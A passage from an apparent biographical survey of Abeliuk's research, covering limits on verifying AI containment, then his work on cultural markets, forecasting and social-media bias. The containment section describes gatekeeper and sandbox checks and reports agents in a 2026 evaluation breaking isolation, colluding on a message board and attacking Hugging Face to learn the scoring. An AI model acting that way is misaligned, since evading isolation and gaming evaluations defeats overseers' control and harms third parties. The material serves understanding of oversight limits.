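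Agents make this harder because they run a network repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues would force the loop to stop with a counter or something similar. Even then, a judge that checks each output separately might approve a series of individually harmless actions that together cause harm.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking one finite machine does not show what it will become after it rewrites itself. No algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether the next version will still be safe. If a second AI supervises the first, the same question applies to the supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that safety can be certified permanently only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. This conclusion is too strong. A program that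 rewrites itself every day to print the next whole number never stops changing what it computes, but a short proof shows that it will only ever print numbers.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who must decide whether to run each program that an AI assistant writes. If the rule is never to perform a forbidden action, the gatekeeper can at least confirm every violation, as with harm. It is harder to check a rule that a program's published report must not depend on a secret. The gatekeeper can run the program with two different secrets and compare the reports, but reports that match so far may differ later, and a report that seems to have ended early may just be slow to continue. No method can confirm every violation of this rule, and none can confirm every case of compliance.

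In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, sufficiently long tests caught all the forbidden actions, but the secrecy test kept rejecting up to 0.37% of the compliant programs however long it ran. Pérez-Acle examined the roughly 5,400 programs still wrongly rejected after 1,024 steps and found that all of them published the same endless report in both runs, but at different speeds.

A time limit makes all these rules decidable, but an always-correct check can take about as long as running the program. The check therefore offers little advantage over a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action when the program attempts it. A memory limit also makes safety decidable, because a program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations. If it hasn't done harm within 2^m steps, it never will. Even for 300 bits, that is more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the check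 can take too long to be practical.

The gatekeeper can do better by not trying to classify every program. It needs a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and the list can include or omit any other safe program. Pérez-Acle's simplest example is a list of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. The guarantee is perfect, but a list that covered what people want from a superintelligence would be far harder to write. Moon and Varshney take another approach in *Containment Verification* (2026). They verify the software around an AI instead of the AI itself, by proving that the software enforces its rules whatever action the AI requests.

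### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. Undecidability doesn't explain this failure of isolation, because engineers can block a connection without predicting what every possible program would do with it.

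## Abeliuk's research on social influence, forecasting, predictability and bias

The containment paper describes a logical obstacle to prediction, since even someone with a program's full code and unlimited time can't always tell what it will do. Much of Abeliuk's other research is also about prediction, but the obstacles there are luck, missing data and the way people react to what they see.

### Hit songs and luck

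Abeliuk's Melbourne work grew out of an experiment called MusicLab, in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let people listen to unknown songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands, in random order. The other group also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, with the most popular at the top. The experimenters split this second group into eight separate "worlds" to watch the same market run eight times. Success was more unequal and harder to predict when people could see what others had chosen.

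This design changed two things at once, because popular songs got both a high count and a good position. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data from 14,000 users and modelled each choice as two steps. A visitor first picks a song to try and then decides whether to download it. They found that other people's choices affected only the first step. Cebrian later co-wrote the containment paper with Abeliuk.

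In the version of this model that Abeliuk uses, the chance that a visitor tries a particular song is

```
v × (αA + D)
divided by the sum of the same product over all songs
```

Here v is the visibility of the song's position in the list, A is the appeal of its name and band, D is its number of downloads so far, and α sets how much appeal counts compared with downloads. Each song also has a quality q, the chance that someone who tries it will download it.

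Suppose there are two songs, X and Y, and the top position is twice as visible as the bottom one. X is better, with a quality of 0.5 to Y's 0.4. Both have an αA of 10, but through early luck, Y has 20 downloads to X's 10. The next visitor behaves as follows.

| Chance that the next visitor | Y on top (ranking by popularity) | X on top (ranking by quality) |
|---|---|---|
| tries X | 25% | 57.1% |
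| tries Y | 75% | 42.9% |
| downloads X | 12.5% | 28.6% |
| downloads Y | 30% | 17.1% |
| downloads either song | 42.5% | 45.7% |

Y has two-thirds of the downloads so far. If the site ranks by popularity, Y gets 71% of new downloads on average, so an accidental lead keeps growing. If the site ranks by quality, X gets 62.5% on average and tends to catch up, even though visitors still see that Y is ahead.

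In *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (2015), Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues studied a "performance ranking", the order of songs that gives the highest expected number of downloads from the next visitor. With two songs, this means putting the better one first. With more songs, an excellent song that few people would click on can rank below a good one that attracts more clicks. The team showed that a computer can find the best order quickly, even though fifty songs have about 3 × 10^64 possible orders.

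Their main theorem is that expected downloads per visitor never fall over time under this ranking when people can see the download counts. In the example, the chance of a download is 45.71% with X on top. If the next visitor downloads X, the chance for the visitor after that rises to 45.83%, and if the next visitor downloads Y, it falls to 45.63%. The rise is larger and more likely than the fall, so the expected chance goes up. With Y on top, the same calculation gives a slight fall. The theorem implies that the performance ranking with visible counts beats, on average, any ranking that hides them. The proof assumes that the site already knows each song's quality.

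The team also ran 400 simulations of a market with 50 songs and 20,000 song choices, in which the site had to estimate quality as it went along. When appeal was unrelated to quality, the performance ranking identified the best song, which got about ten times as many downloads as the others, and the outcome varied very little between runs. In a harder test, better songs had less appealing names. The ranking then made one of the four best songs a hit, but not always the same one.

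Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2015) proved in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* that even the simpler policy of ranking by quality eventually gives the best product a monopoly, with probability one. This may take a long time. If X started with no downloads and an αA of only 1, Y would have an 80% chance of getting the first download even with X ranked first. In the model, each song has the same quality for everybody, so a monopoly is a good result only if people broadly agree about what is good. Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2023) allowed for different tastes in *Stability and Efficiency of Personalised Cultural Markets* and showed that a market of this general kind can still settle into a stable and predictable outcome.

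### The experiment with science stories

In the 2017 paper, Abeliuk and colleagues tested quality ranking on people. They recruited 1,621 volunteers through Google ads and showed each a list of ten science stories. Each volunteer opened one story and chose whether to recommend it. The team measured a story's quality as the share of its readers who recommended it. They tried four ways of presenting the list, each in four worlds of about 100 people.

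| Order of the stories | Recommendations visible? | Average share of the top story | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every story gets the same number of recommendations, to 1, the most extreme inequality. Each of the four worlds that ranked stories by popularity had a different winner, and two of the winners were low-quality stories. In the four worlds that ranked stories by quality and showed the recommendations, the only winners were two stories of similar quality.

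The team measured unpredictability as the average gap in a story's market share between two worlds with the same policy. The gap was significantly smaller for quality ranking with visible recommendations than for popularity ranking (p < 0.01). It wasn't significantly larger than for the two policies that hid the recommendations, but four worlds per policy is very few. The team calculated that confirming a difference of the size they saw would take 16 worlds per policy for the comparison with random order, and 50 for the comparison with hidden recommendations in quality order. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that popularity ranking makes outcomes less predictable, but only weak evidence that visible recommendations don't when stories are ranked by quality.

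Another problem with the comparison's design is that the team estimated quality from all sixteen worlds together. At any moment, every quality-ranked world therefore showed the stories in the same order, while each popularity-ranked world followed its own history. Some of the agreement between the quality-ranked worlds must come from that shared order. The authors acknowledge the related difficulty that a real website has only one world to learn from, and that its estimates of quality may carry the bias of its own past rankings.

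### People and machines forecasting together

At the University of Southern California, Abeliuk worked on forecasts of geopolitical events, using data from a period when several teams were trying to combine human judgment with statistical models. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes one of these efforts, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, as a test of whether people forecast better when they can see a model's predictions.

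That depends partly on whether people pay attention to the model. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) builds on earlier evidence that people often mistrust and underuse such models, and offers a way to estimate how much a forecaster trusts the model. Suppose a forecaster would have put an event at 40%, sees the model's forecast of 80%, and answers 50%. The forecaster has moved a quarter of the way toward the model. A researcher who sees only the final answer needs some estimate of the original 40% to distinguish this forecaster from one who thought 50% all along.

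Moving towards the machine's forecast doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, since the machine may be wrong. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), which is on ANID's list of Abeliuk's articles, reports results on accuracy, measured by the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09.

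When forecasters could see the machine's predictions before answering, their combined forecasts had Brier scores 6% better than those of forecasters who couldn't, roughly the difference between 0.200 and 0.188. Adding the machine's own forecasts when the team pooled people's answers brought a smaller gain, of 2 to 3 percentage points.

The machine may be more useful when human forecasters are scarce. The researchers deleted the forecasts of randomly chosen users to imitate a contest with too many questions for its forecasters. They found that including the machine's forecasts protected the pooled forecast from the loss of those users' forecasts. This seems the more practical result, because an organisation can write more questions more easily than it can find more good forecasters.

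All these figures come from questions for which the team's strongest model was available. That model forecast from patterns in past numbers, so it couldn't be used on questions that lacked a suitable data series. Language models don't need such a series. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) describes an experiment with 991 participants and six questions, in which assistants built on language models made people's forecasts more accurate.

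### Forecasting from incomplete records

Abeliuk, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability limit of partially observed systems*, studied forecasts made from records that contain only a sample of events, as when health authorities don't hear of every infection. They showed that predictability falls when a smaller share of events is recorded, whatever the forecasting method, and that outside signals can't restore it. They checked this on data from disease outbreaks, online discussions and software projects, with tasks that included forecasting new infections and interest in cryptocurrency projects.

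An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a disease causes 100 infections a week on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and each infection has the same independent chance of being recorded. A forecaster with a perfect outside signal knows the true number of infections every week but not which ones the authorities will record. A simple measure of predictability is the share of the week-to-week variance in recorded cases that this forecaster could explain.

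| Share of infections recorded | Variance the forecaster can explain |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 4% |

The rest is chance. This forecaster already knows everything about the disease, so a better model of it wouldn't help. The only way to improve the forecast is to record more cases.

This statistical limit comes from missing data and is unrelated to undecidability. It makes forecasts less accurate by degrees, and in this example it disappears when the records are complete. In the halting problem, the checker already has the whole program and its input, so more data would make no difference. Someone who monitors an AI system by reading a small sample of its actions faces the statistical limit and can reduce it by reading more of those actions.

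Research on limits of this kind has become its own field. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) covers work on time series, networks and dynamical processes. According to the review, this work is useful in practice because designers of forecasting methods can use an estimate of the best possible accuracy to judge how much their methods could still improve.

### Bias on social networks

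In 2023, back in Chile, Abeliuk published *Sesgos algorítmicos en las redes sociales* ("Algorithmic biases in social networks") in Revista Bits de Ciencia, the University of Chile's computing magazine. The article explains two studies he had done with colleagues from Southern California.

The first is about why a trait can look more common than it is. If only Ana in a group of ten uses a certain hashtag, and the other nine each follow her and one other person, then all nine see the hashtag from half of the people they follow, although only a tenth of the group uses it. Abeliuk says such illusions are stronger when popular people are more likely to have the trait and when their followers follow few others, and so pay more attention to each.

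The team found the effect in Twitter data from 2014. Hashtags about the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, and about the Ice Bucket Challenge looked much more popular to users than they were, while the Oscars hashtag looked less popular. Abeliuk thinks the illusion may have helped some of these topics spread, but the data aren't enough to tell whether it did.

The team also proposed estimating how common a trait really is by asking randomly chosen followers what they see among the accounts they follow. Followers tend to follow more accounts than a random user does, so their impressions vary less. Abeliuk reports that this gives smaller errors than other methods. But the poll would be badly wrong in Ana's group, where every follower would answer 50%, however many people took part.

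For the second study, the team audited Twitter's timeline in June 2020 using four pairs of automated accounts. Both accounts in a pair followed the same people, but one saw Twitter's personalised timeline and the other saw posts in reverse chronological order. The team chose whom to follow at random from a list of 200 popular accounts, for and against science, that were active in discussions of COVID-19. They collected 14,213 tweets, and the automated accounts saw less than a tenth of what the followed accounts had posted.

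Activity was already unequal, with a Gini coefficient above 0.5. Abeliuk notes that Chile's coefficient for income, which people consider high, is about 0.45. In the personalised timelines the coefficient ranged from 0.585 to 0.703, so a few accounts took up even more of what a user saw. The chronological timelines ranged from 0.565 to 0.608. The gap was widest for one set of accounts, with 0.703 in the personalised timeline and 0.565 in the chronological one.

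Abeliuk concludes that every form of ranking amplifies inequality, even chronological order, which one would expect to be neutral. Some of the extra inequality in the chronological timelines could come from sampling alone, because a small sample often looks more unequal than the whole it came from. If two accounts post ten tweets each and a user sees two of the twenty at random, there is nearly an even chance that both come from the same account. The comparison between the chronological and personalised timelines is stronger evidence against personalisation, although the audit covered only one topic in one month. The automated accounts also never clicked on anything, so Twitter had little to personalise from, and the effect on real users could be different.

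Abeliuk argues more broadly in the article that bias comes from people and algorithms acting on each other. Users prefer posts that confirm what they believe, and algorithms learn from those preferences and then show them a narrower set of posts. Abeliuk discusses a Facebook study of 10 million American users, which found that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did. He criticizes the study for taking a snapshot, which can't capture effects that build up over time. The article ends with a call for social media companies to be more transparent so that outsiders can study these effects.

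### CENIA, language models and public statements

This work fits CENIA's "Human-centered AI" line, whose researchers, according to CENIA, also design AI tools that are open and available to everyone. When the newspaper *El Mercurio* and a Chilean university named Abeliuk one of the country's 100 young leaders, he took the award as a sign of interest in making the work more visible to the public, since almost no one but his "peers" read it.

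The list kept by ANID shows a turn towards language models. One article is about using them to classify messages in emergencies with few or no worked examples, and another about simulating social media conversations with artificial users. Both continue Abeliuk's older interests in online crowds and how information spreads.

Abeliuk's only known statement about superintelligence, catastrophic risk from AI or laws to prevent it is the containment paper, which he wrote with others. The history of AI that he wrote with Gutiérrez for Revista Bits de Ciencia (2021) cites that paper but doesn't discuss the theorem. The magazine's 2023 issue includes an article on whether we can contain generative AI, but Ricardo Baeza-Yates wrote it. The closest Abeliuk has come to a policy position of his own is the call for transparency from social media companies.
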